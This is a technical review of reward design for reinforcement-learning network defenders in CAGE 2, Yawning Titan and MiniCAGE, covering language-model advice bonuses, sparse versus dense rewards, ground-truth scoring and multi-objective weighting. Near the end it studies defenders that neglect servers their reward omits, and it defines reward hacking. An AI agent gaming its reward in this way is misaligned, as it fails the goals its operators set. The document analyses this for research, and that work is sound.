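The language model also wrote "aggressive" and "stealthy" versions of the points attached to the attacker's actions. The attacker's final, damaging action is worth 50 points in the baseline table, 150 in the aggressive one and 15 in the stealthy one, with a further recurring charge of 50 in the last two. Mukherjee and colleagues trained a defender with each of the nine combinations and ran 50 test episodes. They measured how long the defender held off the first damaging action, a result that does not depend on the reward.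 The attacker needed more than this number of steps in 95% of episodes:

| Defender's table | Baseline attack points | Stealthy attack points | Aggressive attack points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, −20 per decoy | 15 | 13 | 10 |
| Proactive, +20 per decoy | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Proactive, −5 per decoy | 11 | 18 | 15 |

Rewarding the agent for using decoys never gave the longest delay. A small penalty for using them did best in two of the three columns, which suggests that defensive actions should carry a small penalty rather than a bonus. The evidence is weak, because with 50 episodes the 95% mark depends on the two or three fastest attacks.

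The experiment does not support the researchers' conclusion that a defender should switch between policies according to the type of attacker it meets. All nine agents faced the same scripted attacker, and only the points that the defender lost to it changed. The natural choice is therefore to always use the agent that delayed the attacker by 18 steps.

### Advice as a small bonus

*Ask the Expert* keeps the environment's reward and adds a language model's advice to it during training. The method repeats this procedure:

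1. PPO plays 2,048 steps, choosing all the actions itself.
2. The program finds the steps in which the attacker had just compromised another host.
3. After a warm-up period, it sends up to 20 such situations to the language model once every ten rounds. The model recommends an action for a host, such as restoring it.
4. If the agent's own action in one of those steps matched the current advice, the program adds 0.01 points to the reward for that step. Related actions earn a fraction of this.
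5. PPO updates its policy using the adjusted rewards.

Training lasted 300,000 steps, which allows for only about 13 consultations. The finished defender runs without the language model.

This bonus rewards an action, so it is not a difference of state potentials, and the researchers do not claim that it preserves the best policy. However, an agent that earned the full bonus at every step would collect at most 0.63 discounted points over 100 steps at a discount factor of 0.99. The best policy under the adjusted reward can therefore be at most 0.63 discounted points worse than the best policy under the original one. The bonus also cannot make a loop of compromise and repair worthwhile, because the penalty for a single restore is 100 times as large.

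This limit assumes the bonus and penalties are in the same units. Training software often rescales rewards before learning. If it rescaled them here before adding the 0.01, the bonus could be worth much more relative to the penalties. The researchers mention normalisation but do not say whether they applied it to the rewards.

Other methods also use advice without changing the agent's final objective. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method that gradually reduces the bonus so that the agent finishes training on the original reward. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), a model that interprets images guides the potential. Wrong advice can then slow learning but cannot change which policy is best, as long as the final potential is zero.

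For comparison, the *Ask the Expert* researchers trained plain PPO and three strengths of potential-based shaping, with a potential that fell as the visible threat rose. These are the average total rewards at the end of training, with the best of the three strengths in the last column:

| Setting | With advice | Plain PPO | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1, B-line | −22.3 | −25.9 | −34.4 |
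| CAGE 1, Meander | −9.7 | −27.7 | −18.0 |
| CAGE 2, B-line | −17.9 | −21.5 | −24.7 |
| CAGE 2, Meander | −28.6 | −30.4 | −34.2 |

The advised agents finished first in all four settings and learned faster. After 100,000 steps against B-line in CAGE 2, they averaged −61.3, compared with −89.7 for plain PPO. Potential-based shaping ended up behind plain PPO in three settings. The theorem allows this, because it concerns the best policy and not the speed of learning. The formula given for the shaping baseline also has no correction for the last step, so shaping may not have preserved the best policy in these 100-step episodes.

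Some of the gaps in final score might close with longer training. Plain PPO scored −30.4 against Meander in CAGE 2, while the retrained contest winner in the 2023 study reached −17.0 after about 25 times as many steps, though it also had a built-in rule for placing decoys. The evidence is stronger that advised agents learn faster at first.

It is less clear that the result is due to the language model. Before the model gives any advice, the program gives small bonuses for restoring newly compromised hosts and removing intruders from them. Whenever the model's latest answer leaves out a newly compromised host, the program assigns the full bonus to restoring it. A fixed rule that gave 0.01 points for restoring any newly compromised host might do just as well, but the study did not test one.

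Another problem is that the bonuses rely on one of the "magic" observations that no real network supplies. The program finds newly compromised hosts by reading a "reward breakdown", which lists the penalties for each host and which the researchers describe as visible to the defender. But in CAGE 2 those penalties follow the attacker's actual root access, so the breakdown is effectively a list of compromised hosts.

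The trained policy does not need the breakdown, but the method needs it to keep learning on a live network. The comparison may also be uneven. If the shaping baseline computed its threat score from the observation, as its formula indicates, the advised agents had more accurate guidance as well as a different kind of bonus.

The scores in the table are totals of the environment's own reward, without the bonuses, so they are comparable across the three methods, but any flaws in that reward also affect the scores. An 18-point improvement against Meander in CAGE 1 could come from fewer intrusions, shorter ones or fewer restores. Bates and colleagues point out that the reward does not count an intrusion that the defender repairs within the same step.

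## Sparse and dense rewards compared

A designer can reduce a reward to a single distinction, such as whether any machine is compromised, instead of adding guidance to it. Researchers call this a sparse reward, and they call one that adds up many penalties and incentives dense. Bates and colleagues compared the two kinds in 2026, but first they needed a way to score agents trained on different rewards.

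### The ground truth score

Comparing returns can be very misleading when the rewards differ. In one set of experiments, agents that gained a point for every step with no compromised nodes averaged 100 points over 100 steps, while agents that lost a point only when every node was compromised averaged 0.0. Each average was the highest possible for its reward, but the first group averaged 0.9 compromised nodes and the second averaged 9.3.

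Returns also miss any intrusion that blue repairs within the same step. The ground truth score includes such intrusions by taking the larger of two counts:

$$\text{Score}_{GT}(t) = \max(m_t^{\text{intra}},\; m_t^{\text{end}})$$

Here m_t^intra is the number of compromised nodes counted between the two players' actions in step t, and m_t^end is the number at the end of the step. In the earlier example, where red takes a third node and blue then restores one, the score is max(3, 2) = 3. If red had done nothing and blue had only scanned the network, the reward and the observation would have been the same, but the score would have been max(2, 2) = 2. Published results are averages of this score over all steps, and lower is better.

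The hidden events can be very common. In these Yawning Titan experiments, red attacks in 90% of steps and always succeeds. If red moves first and blue always repairs the damage immediately, every step ends with a clean network and a perfect reward, even though red took a node in about 90 of the 100 steps. The best possible score in that setting is 0.9 rather than 0.

### Five rewards

| Reward | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE |
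|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no node is compromised | +1 if no host is compromised and red is still in the user subnet |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every node is compromised | −1 if red disrupts the operational server |
| Combined sparse | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Simple dense | −1 per compromised node | Not used |
| Complex dense | −1 per compromised node, −0.5 per restore, −0.25 per decoy | The standard CAGE 2 reward |

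A reward is "sparse" if few states earn it, even if the agent receives it often. A good defender, for example, collects the sparse positive reward at nearly every step. Usage varies even within one research group. In 2023, *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* called CAGE 2's penalties sparse because they arrive only when something goes wrong, while the 2026 study calls the same reward dense.

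The Yawning Titan networks were lines of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 nodes, and red always entered at the same node. Blue could scan the network or restore a node, and in half of the experiments it could also place decoys. The experiments used three orders of play: red first, blue first, and an alternating order with a random start, in which red sometimes acted twice before blue could respond. Bates and colleagues trained 25 agents with PPO for every combination, 3,750 in all, and tested each for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. They then repeated the experiments that included decoys with DQN.

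### Results in Yawning Titan

These are the ground truth scores with decoys available, averaged over network sizes and orders of play:

| Reward | PPO | PPO, worst 5% of cases | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined sparse | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.12 |
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.48 |
| Complex dense | 6.21 | 6.52 | 5.44 |
| Simple dense | 6.29 | 6.60 | 3.80 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 10.90 | 5.98 |

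The two rewards that include a point for a clean network did best. With 50 nodes and red moving first, all 25 PPO agents trained on each of these rewards reached the perfect score of 0.9 (lower is better). None of the 50 agents trained on the dense rewards did. They averaged 12.53 with the simple version and 10.05 with the complex one.

At least one published figure for the complex dense reward must be wrong, because an average of 8.73 compromised nodes is impossible in a network of five. The breakdowns by network size and by order of play both average 7.63 for this reward, but the overall average is listed as 6.21. The two sparse rewards rank above it with either average.

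The sparse negative reward did badly for two reasons. It treats 49 compromised nodes out of 50 the same as none, so an agent that only slows red down already has a perfect return. Its signal also fades during training. The agent can learn by comparing episodes in which it loses the whole network with those in which it doesn't, but once it stops losing the whole network, every episode returns zero and it has nothing left to learn from. The sparse positive reward, in contrast, becomes more frequent as the defender improves.

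The general ranking had exceptions when blue moved first and had no decoys. In that setting, a step can end with a clean network only if red does nothing, which happens at most 10% of the time, so the sparse positive reward is rare and mostly a matter of luck. *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025), a smaller study of three rewards, had already found that the dense reward did better in this setting on networks of 10 or more nodes. In the 2026 results, the simple dense reward also did better at 50 nodes, scoring 8.30 (lower is better), compared with 12.68 for sparse positive and 14.31 for combined sparse.

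With DQN, the simple dense reward also had the best average when blue moved first and had decoys, at 0.77 compared with 1.25 for combined sparse and 2.12 for sparse positive. These averages have large uncertainty, but they don't support the study's statement that a sparse reward performed best with DQN in every configuration.

### The random order of play

Bates and colleagues consider the alternating order the most realistic, since a real attacker doesn't wait for its turn. It is also the hardest. Without decoys, even perfect repairs leave an average of about 1.35 compromised nodes. In a step where blue moves first, red takes one node 90% of the time, for an average of 0.9. Red then moves first in the next step, and two attacks in a row give an average of 1.8. The mean of 0.9 and 1.8 is 1.35.

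On ten nodes, agents trained on both sparse rewards averaged exactly that, while the dense rewards led to 6.85 and 8.79. On 50 nodes with decoys, every reward struggled:

| Reward | Average score | Best of 25 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Combined sparse | 18.04 | 0.94 |
| Sparse positive | 26.98 | 0.94 |
| Complex dense | 31.44 | 27.34 |
| Simple dense | 32.39 | 27.67 |

Few of the agents trained with sparse rewards performed close to the average. Some training runs found an excellent defence, and others must have failed about as badly as the dense ones. A smaller split occurred when blue moved first. Of the 25 sparse positive agents, 23 kept red out completely, and the other two must have averaged about 17 compromised nodes to produce the published mean of 1.36. A designer who can run training many times and keep the best agent would benefit a lot from a sparse reward here, but one who can run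 it only once risks ending up with an agent that defends poorly.

The algorithm also affected the score. Averaged over all network sizes, the combined sparse reward scored 4.50 in this order with PPO and 1.23 with DQN.

Bates and colleagues also report that training was steadier with sparse rewards, measured by how much the learning curve fluctuates. But they calculate this from each agent's own episodic reward, so the measure has the same problem that the ground truth score was meant to avoid. A curve that can drop to −1,000 can fluctuate by far more points than one that stays between 0 and 100. The number of runs that reached the best possible score is better evidence.

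### Sign, sparsity or scale

The successful rewards contain positive numbers and the unsuccessful ones contain only penalties, so the sign might have been the cause. To check, Bates and colleagues subtracted 1 from the sparse positive reward, which gives 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise. They also turned the simple dense reward positive, with +1 for every node that is not compromised. On ten nodes, with decoys and the random order, the results were:

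| Reward | Ground truth score |
|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 0.99 |
| Sparse positive, minus 1 | 1.22 |
| Simple dense | 6.33 |
| Simple dense, made positive | 6.80 |

Changing the sign made little difference, so the sign doesn't explain the gap. The study attributes the gap to sparsity, but the shifted reward is hardly sparse, since it gives a penalty in every state except one. Like the original, it only distinguishes a clean network from any other and doesn't count nodes.

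It is less obvious why a reward that counts nodes should hurt. In the simplest setting, the simple dense reward and the sparse positive one have the same best policy. When red moves first, restoring the entry node at every step ends each step with a clean network, which earns the maximum under both rewards. The sparse agents restored a node in all 100 steps, while the dense agents did not learn to. Bates and colleagues argue that dense rewards bias agents towards worse strategies, but in this setting the dense reward favoured the best strategy and the agents failed to learn it.

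The scale of the rewards may be the cause. On 50 nodes, the simple dense reward can reach −50 in one step, while the sparse positive reward never exceeds 1. PPO trains one part of its network to choose actions and another to predict the return, and the standard software caps the combined size of their updates. Large prediction errors can then use up most of the cap and leave little room for improving the policy. Bates and colleagues ran into this problem when they added various constants to the sparse positive reward. The effect mostly disappeared once they separated the two parts and capped each one's updates on its own.

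None of the rewards in these experiments divides the number of compromised nodes by the size of the network, which would keep a dense reward between −1 and 0, and none uses potential-based shaping. The experiments therefore show that agents learned poorly from these dense rewards with default settings, but not whether a rescaled dense reward would have worked as well as the sparse ones.

### A narrower result in MiniCAGE

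The Yawning Titan task has an unusually simple solution, since one repeated action is enough when red moves first. MiniCAGE is a better test. Bates and colleagues trained 25 agents on each reward against the B-line attacker. These are the PPO results, with counts per 100-step episode:

| Measure | Sparse positive | Combined sparse | Sparse negative | Standard CAGE 2 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
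| Ground truth score | 1.29 | 1.35 | 2.77 | 1.41 |
| Score in the worst 5% of cases | 3.11 | 2.93 | 3.64 | 2.02 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 2.56 | 4.93 | 0.03 |
| Privileged access, operational server | 0.33 | 3.94 | 11.55 | 8.12 |
| Privileged access, enterprise hosts | 1.31 | 2.72 | 2.25 | 21.80 |
| Privileged access, user hosts | 20.64 | 22.16 | 1.07 | 4.20 |
| Restores by blue | 66.33 | 75.18 | 28.60 | 85.58 |

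The sparse positive reward still has the best average, but its advantage over the standard reward has shrunk to 9%, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (1.24 to 1.34 and 1.31 to 1.51). The results for the combined sparse reward can't be distinguished from those for the standard one. The sparse advantage grew with network size in Yawning Titan, at least up to 20 nodes, but nearly vanished in the more realistic simulator. These results only partly support the claim in Bates and colleagues' conference summary that the advantage grows with the size and realism of the environment.

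In the worst 5% of cases, however, the sparse positive agents did worse, with about three compromised hosts compared with about two for the standard agents. DQN produced the same pattern, with a slightly better average for sparse positive (1.48 against 1.57) but a worse tail (2.97 against 2.32). The study's general claim that sparse rewards give lower-risk policies therefore holds in Yawning Titan but not in MiniCAGE.

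Red also disrupted the operational server more often against the sparse positive agents, 28 times in 100 episodes instead of three. Agents trained on the combined sparse reward did far worse, allowing 256 disruptions in 100 episodes, even though that reward adds a penalty for disruption. Agents trained on the penalty alone allowed the most, so the penalty evidently did not teach these agents to prevent disruptions.

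### Fewer break-ins, but perhaps longer ones

Bates and colleagues defend the sparse positive reward by pointing to where red gained privileged access. Against the standard agents, red did so about 30 times per episode on the operational server and the enterprise hosts. Against the sparse positive agents, it did so fewer than twice, and nearly all of its successes were on user machines, which matter least. This pattern appears much safer.

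These figures seem to count successful escalations, though, not how long red kept the access. A defender that keeps evicting an intruder gives it more chances to break in again, while one that never evicts it may record only one escalation. The sparse negative agents had the fewest total escalations, about 15, but the worst ground truth score.

The study's results allow a rough estimate of how long red kept root access. Bates and colleagues rescored every agent with the standard CAGE 2 reward, and the sparse positive agents averaged −1.37 per step, or −137 per episode. Restores account for 66 of those lost points and disruptions for 3. If the usual formula applies, the remaining 68 must be penalties for continuing root access. The penalty for a user machine is only 0.1 points per step, so red must have held servers for long stretches in some episodes. The same subtraction leaves 13 points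 for the standard agents, which suggests that they usually repaired a server within the step in which red took it.

This estimate is rough because it combines averages from separate tables. For the combined sparse reward it leaves almost nothing, which looks too low for agents that let red disrupt the server so often. Sparse positive also looks better by the median than by the mean, with the median agent scoring −0.97 per step, compared with −1.09 for the standard reward. Probably most sparse positive agents did fine and a few poor ones lowered the mean.

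The comparison also calls for caution because the standard agents were weak. They averaged −99 points per episode, and 86 of those points came from restores. In the contest results that Kiely and colleagues published, the best single-policy PPO entry lost only about 17 points against the same attacker, so it can't have averaged more than about 17 restores per episode. The standard agents therefore restored constantly because they hadn't learned to do without it, not because the CAGE 2 reward favours it.

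The contest ran on an older version of the simulator, and its entrants tuned their agents, while Bates and colleagues used default settings throughout. Using default settings for every reward was fair in one sense, but it makes a reward that needs more tuning look worse than it is. Results from Yawning Titan also weaken their argument that sparse rewards make agents restore nodes less often. When red moved first, the sparse agents restored a node at every step, while the complex dense agents did so in only 81% of steps.

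### Counting every machine equally

The ground truth score builds in a judgement about which machines matter, because it gives a receptionist's laptop the same weight as the server that runs the factory. Suppose one defence leaves two user machines compromised throughout an episode and another leaves only the operational server compromised. The first scores 2 and the second scores 1, so the second looks better. The CAGE 2 reward reverses this ranking, because the first defence loses 0.2 points per step and the second loses at least 1, plus 10 for each disruption.

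In MiniCAGE, the way the score weights hosts could affect which reward ranks first. The score treats all hosts alike, as does the sparse positive reward, whereas the standard reward trains an agent to prioritise servers. The ranking reverses when agents are measured by mean CAGE 2 reward. The standard agents then get −0.99 per step, compared with −1.01 for combined sparse and −1.37 for sparse positive. Each reward does best on the measure most like it, and a gap of 0.12 hosts is too small to show which reward is better.

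The objection is much weaker in Yawning Titan, where all nodes have the same role. If the score were biased towards any reward there, it would be the simple dense one, which counts compromised nodes at the end of the step. That reward still lost by a wide margin.

Bates and colleagues answer that the priorities in the CAGE 2 reward are also poor. The penalty is 0.1 points for both an operational host and a user machine, for example, although red needs fewer steps to reach the operational server from the operational host. They also suggest that the best way to protect the server under this reward may be to sacrifice enterprise hosts and keep red stuck close to its target, which they call untenable in a real network. Many security teams would agree, but a factory that stops when one server stops might reasonably accept more trouble elsewhere to protect it, and a count of machines can't reflect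 that preference. Reporting disruptions and server access alongside the score, as Bates and colleagues did in their appendices, lets readers apply their own priorities.

### Starting in the goal state

Bates and colleagues attribute part of the success of sparse rewards to each episode beginning with a clean or nearly clean network. The agent starts in the state that earns the reward and only has to learn to stay there. They do not claim that sparse rewards are better in every setting.

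A rough calculation shows how much this helps. In a 50-node network with no decoys, where red moves first, blue has 51 actions if it can restore each node separately. An agent that acts at random ends its first step with a clean network about 12% of the time, either because red did nothing or because the agent happened to restore the right node. Over 25,000 training episodes, even an agent that never improved would therefore collect nearly 3,000 rewards on first steps alone, about 440 of them after restoring the right node.

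Research on robots supports the idea that early contact with the goal matters most. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated arms to reach a target. One reward measured the distance to the target at every step, and another was −1 per step until the arm reached it. Arms trained with the constant penalty learned more slowly but eventually reached the target two to three times as fast. On the harder version of the task, they also scored higher on the distance-based reward.

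The best early sign of success was how often an untrained robot arm hit the target by chance. Vasan and colleagues treat ten hits in 20,000 steps as enough. The random defender above would get about 24 hits on first steps alone, although a threshold for robot arms may not apply to networks.

Attackers reach their goal only after a long chain of actions. Simon and colleagues list sparse and delayed rewards among the main difficulties of training simulated penetration testers.

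Hicks and colleagues recommend sparse rewards for defenders, provided episodes start from an uncompromised network. They add that training on small networks before large ones may make the reward easier to find. Two of them also ran the 2026 study, so their advice isn't independent support for it.

A designer may also have to define the goal so that the agent can reach it. In CAGE 2, red has a permanent foothold on one host, so a defending agent could never earn a reward for having no compromised hosts. The MiniCAGE version of this reward has to exclude that host.

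The condition would not hold at all for a defender brought in after a break-in. Suppose red already holds 20 of 50 nodes in Yawning Titan and takes another 0.9 per step on average, while blue repairs one per step. Even with perfect play, blue would reduce red's total by only 0.1 nodes per step and need about 200 steps to clean the network, twice the length of an episode. The sparse positive reward would stay at zero for the whole episode, while the simple dense reward would reflect every repair.

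## Balancing several security objectives

Counting compromised machines does not show what an intruder did with them. Stealing payroll records, altering them and taking the payroll system offline are different kinds of harm, and preventing one can make another worse. NIST's *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199* (2004), which US government agencies use to rate their computer systems, separates three objectives:

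- confidentiality, which fails when someone discloses information without authorisation
- integrity, which fails when someone changes or destroys information without authorisation
- availability, which fails when people cannot reach or use information or a system

Agencies rate the harm from each kind of failure as low, moderate or high, according to their own circumstances. These ratings stay separate, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning needs a single number. The usual solution is a weighted sum of the losses:

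$$L = w_C L_C + w_I L_I + w_A L_A, \qquad w_C + w_I + w_A = 1$$

Suppose an intruder has reached a database server. Restoring it stops the theft of records but takes the server offline while staff need it. Leaving it running has the opposite effect. With losses on a scale from 0 to 1, the weights decide which action is better:

| | Restore the server | Leave it running |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality loss | 0.1 | 0.7 |
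| Integrity loss | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Availability loss | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Total, confidentiality first (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Total, availability first (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 0.51 | 0.17 |

Before training, the designer has to choose a weight for each security objective without knowing whether the next attacker will steal files or cut off electricity. *BlueSTAR* (2026), which tests defenders on live practice networks, treats availability as critical in its power-grid scenario but gives confidentiality the most weight in its file-theft scenario.

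Organisations also rank security objectives differently. Oesch and colleagues suggest that a payment-card network might put confidentiality first, while Wikipedia might put availability first. They propose adjustable reward weights so that an organisation can change its priorities without retraining. This works only if the agent observed the weights during training, or if the designer trained several policies to choose from, because a finished policy no longer uses the reward.

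### One policy for each set of weights

O'Driscoll, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence*, trained several policies. They enlarged the CAGE 2 network to nine user machines and six enterprise servers. Alongside the usual penalties, they added a second score for how many ports simulated users could reach on randomly chosen machines. They then trained 11 policies, raising the weight on users' access from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The averages in their appendix, which appear to be in order of weight, include these:

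| Weight on users' access | Defence score | Access score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −687 | 2,360 |
| 0.6 | −1,159 | 4,817 |
| 1 | −4,577 | 5,498 |

A weight of 0.6 doubled users' access and lowered the defence score by 473 points. Raising the weight to 1 added only 14% more access and lowered the defence score by another 3,417 points. However, the access score rises when the defender starts new services, and a standard CAGE 2 defender can start only decoys, so part of the gain may be access to fake services that no user needs.

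An operator could keep all 11 policies and switch between them as an incident develops. In a demonstration, switching halfway through an episode changed both scores. The drawback is training time, since each policy takes about four hours. Three objectives with the same spacing would require 66 sets of weights.

O'Driscoll and colleagues also tried a single network that takes the desired scores as an input. Changing those scores hardly changed the network's behaviour. They suggest that the method works poorly when outcomes are random, because it cannot distinguish high scores that result from good actions from those that result from luck.

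Maximizing a weighted sum can also rule out a reasonable compromise. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. For any weights that sum to 1, at least one of the first two policies totals 5 or more, while the third totals 4, so the balanced policy is never chosen. Chebyshev scaling instead picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall from the ideal is smallest. With equal weights and an ideal of (10, 10), the largest shortfalls are 5, 5 and 3, so the balanced policy is chosen. In the CAGE 2 experiments, this method produced some marginally better policies, but more of its policies clustered at the extremes.

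### Measuring resilience

Weights can also judge a finished defender without influencing its training. Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, use them this way for a payroll network with an authentication server, a database server and a web server. Their "resilience drop" over a period of T steps is

$$\Delta R = \sum_i w_i \sum_j n_j \, c_{ij}$$

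Here n_j is the number of steps in which the attacker disrupts server j, and c_ij is how much each of those disruptions harms objective i. Dividing the drop by its largest possible value gives a number from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Calculating this number over successive short periods shows whether a defender recovered or lost slowly.

Cadet and colleagues tested five defenders. The attacker disrupted critical servers 964 times per episode when the defender only monitored the network, and twice per episode against the best defender, which cleaned or restored machines as soon as it found signs of an intruder and otherwise placed decoys. This defender ranked first under every set of objective weights in the study. Weights affect the choice of defender only when each candidate does better than the others on some objective.

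Like the ground truth score, the formula doesn't count downtime caused by the defender, so it doesn't reflect the conflict in the database example. *BlueSTAR* fixes this by subtracting points for damage the defender does.

### Servers outside the reward

*Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, from October 2026, adapts this measure to study a defender whose reward omits something its operator cares about. Its smallest network has 16 hosts, including the same three critical servers. The researchers removed those servers from the CAGE 2 reward and trained a defender with PPO for 500,000 steps with each of five random seeds. They then tested each agent for 100 episodes.

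The authentication server matters for all three objectives, the database server for confidentiality and availability, and the web server for integrity and availability. The study uses weights of 0.6 for confidentiality and 0.2 each for integrity and availability. It credits them to Cadet and colleagues, although their 2025 paper uses either equal weights or 0.8 for availability and 0.1 for each of the others. With the study's weights and equal costs, disrupting the authentication server counts as 1, the database server as 0.8 and the web server as 0.4. An attacker that disrupts the database server in 5 of 20 steps causes a drop of 5 × 0.8 / 20 = 0.2.

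Against an attacker that targeted the critical servers, the PPO agent earned the highest reward, −588 per episode, compared with −3,199 for a defender that only monitored the network. Yet both had a resilience drop of 0.61. The agent had learned to protect the machines counted in its reward and left the three critical servers undefended. The reward omitted those servers by design, so the result shows that this problem can occur but not how common it is.

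### A bonus during training

The first remedy adds a term to the reward for a chosen objective:

$$r_t = \tilde r_t + \lambda b_t$$

Here r̃_t is the rescaled CAGE reward, b_t is 1 if the agent's action serves the objective and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bonus. The main result is an "alignment score", the share of steps in which the agent's action served the objective. With λ = 3, the score averaged 0.91 across the three objectives on 16 hosts. It fell to 0.83 on 31 hosts, 0.45 on 46 and 0.09 on 61, even though the researchers increased training in proportion to the network's size.

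They suggest, but did not test, that the bonus became too rare or too diluted for the agent to learn from. The number of actions grew from 178 to 673 over the same range. An encoding that applies the same weights to every host might have performed better, so the collapse may not be a general flaw of training bonuses.

### Mixing two policies at run time

The second remedy leaves the trained policy alone and mixes it with another one while the defender is running:

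$$\pi(a \mid o) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{RL}}(a \mid o) + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{align}}(a \mid o)$$

A program computes the second policy, π_align, without reinforcement learning. It scores each action by how much it would help the chosen objective in the next step. It then measures the distance d between that score and the best attainable score, and makes the action's probability proportional to e^(−d).

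The scale of these distances strongly affects the action probabilities. If one of the 178 actions is ideal and the rest are at distance 1, the ideal action has a probability of 1.5%, compared with 99% if the rest are at distance 10.

Suppose the trained policy prefers to restore the operational server, while the second policy wants to restore the database server:

| Action | Trained policy | Second policy | Mix, α = 0.25 | Mix, α = 0.5 |
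|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the database server | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.475 |
| Restore the operational server | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.375 |
| Place a decoy | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The preferred option changes when α passes about 0.43. An operator can change α during an incident without retraining, but someone still has to specify which servers matter and which actions help them.

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with the study, had already tested this approach in text-based adventure games. It mixed game-playing agents with classifiers that recognised harmful actions such as killing or stealing. The agents averaged 29.7 game points on their own and 15.6 with α = 0.5. With full mixing (α = 1), they averaged 11.9, no better than the 12.0 scored by an agent that acted at random.

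The network defender's reward fell in a similar way. With confidentiality as the objective, it dropped from −588 to −991 at α = 0.5, then to −3,648 at α = 1. The trained policy still gets about half the turns to defend the rest of the network at α = 0.5, but none at α = 1.

An adaptive version tries to avoid making this trade-off all the time. It sets α to 1 when the defender observes that the attacker has disrupted a relevant server, and to 0 otherwise. Against an attacker that ignored the critical servers, it earned almost the same reward as the PPO agent, −731 compared with −729. But it responds only after damage has begun, at the earliest one step after the attacker disrupts a server. The researchers suggest switching α in response to earlier warning signs instead.

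### Aligned actions and actual damage

The alignment score counts the agent's choices, so it provides little evidence of whether the servers stayed safe. For mixing, the score also follows almost directly from the method. The second policy picks actions by the same kind of calculation that defines an aligned action, and the PPO agent scored zero. A mix with α = 0.5 should therefore score about 0.5, and full mixing about 1, on a network of any size. The adaptive agent's steady 0.52 probably means that its switch was on about half the time.

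Resilience drop is a better test because it measures what the attacker achieved. These results are for the availability objective, which covers all three servers:

| Defender | Alignment, 16 hosts | Resilience drop, 16 hosts | Reward, 16 hosts | Alignment, 61 hosts | Resilience drop, 61 hosts | Reward, 61 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 0 | 0.61 | −3,199 | 0 | 0.63 | −9,248 |
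| PPO | 0 | 0.61 | −588 | 0 | 0.61 | −2,358 |
| Training bonus, λ = 3 | 0.89 | 0.01 | −1,146 | 0.00 | 0.61 | −2,938 |
| Mixing, α = 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.15 | −1,947 | 0.51 | 0.14 | −17,833 |
| Mixing, α = 1 | 1.00 | 0.09 | −5,492 | 1.00 | 0.08 | −47,764 |
| Adaptive switch | 0.52 | 0.08 | −1,842 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −17,074 |

The adaptive agent protected the servers as well as full mixing did, with half the alignment score and about a third of the lost reward. On 16 hosts, the agent trained with the bonus protected the servers better than either. It also did better there against attackers that took a direct route to the servers, a behavior the agents had not encountered in training. The collapse on 61 hosts also appears in this measure, with the bonus-trained agent protecting the servers no better than plain PPO.

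On the largest network, both kinds of mixing earned less reward than monitoring alone. Restoring a machine at every step would deduct only 500 points per episode, so most of the loss must have another cause. Perhaps the attacker, kept away from the critical servers, did more damage to the machines that the CAGE reward covers. The size of the loss is hard to interpret. Full mixing lost 95.5 points per step, but the reward formula printed in the study could deduct at most 72, even if all 61 hosts were servers under the attacker's control, so the code must count or weight some penalties differently.

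For confidentiality on 16 hosts, alignment scores ranged from 0.52 to 1.00 across the five versions of the remedies, but resilience always dropped by 0.27 to 0.29. This is probably because the attacker turned to the web server, which the confidentiality objective leaves out. Each disruption of that server counts as 0.4, so disrupting it in 70% of steps would give a drop of 0.28. The integrity objective leaves out the database server, and disrupting that in 70% of steps would give a drop of 0.56. The measured drops for integrity were 0.51 to 0.57, barely better than with no protection.

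The researchers defined the bonus by inverting the resilience measure, so that it credits damage "prevented or resolved". The agent earns credit for rescuing a server but nothing for one the attacker never touched. In principle, this could also reward the agent for letting intruders back in, as other clean-up bonuses can, though the study does not report an agent doing so.

On 16 hosts, the agent trained with the availability bonus had a resilience drop of 0.01, so it cannot have been allowing frequent disruptions in order to repair them. But it chose aligned actions in 89% of steps, far more often than there were disruptions to repair. It may have been evicting intruders who had not yet disrupted anything, or restoring servers that were already healthy. Resilience drop does not count an intruder's access before a disruption or the downtime from a restore, and the published tables do not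 list either separately.

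## Testing what the agent has learned

Suppose a trained CAGE 2 defender ignores an intruder with root access to a user machine for the last nine steps of an episode. The reward could be the cause. Restoring the machine loses 1 point and prevents the loss of at most 0.9, so the defender scores higher by doing nothing. If the designer wanted the machine cleaned, this is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward through behaviour that does not serve the designer's goal. The cause could also be a simulator artefact, a quirk of the program that a real network would not have. In the original CAGE 2 code, some exploits did not reliably trigger the penalty for a compromised host, so the defender may have learned to treat certain intruders as harmless. The defender may also lack information, because about 5% of exploits of most kinds never appear in its observation.

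The total reward cannot distinguish these explanations, and each needs a different fix. The tests below can narrow them down. Their order matters because an early failure makes later results hard to interpret. For example, an agent that barely beats random choice has little skill to lose when it faces a new attacker.

| Test | Fault it can reveal | How the fault shows | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
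| 1. Run random and do-nothing agents | The agent learned little, or the task is too easy | The trained agent barely beats them | The training, the scenario or the list of actions |
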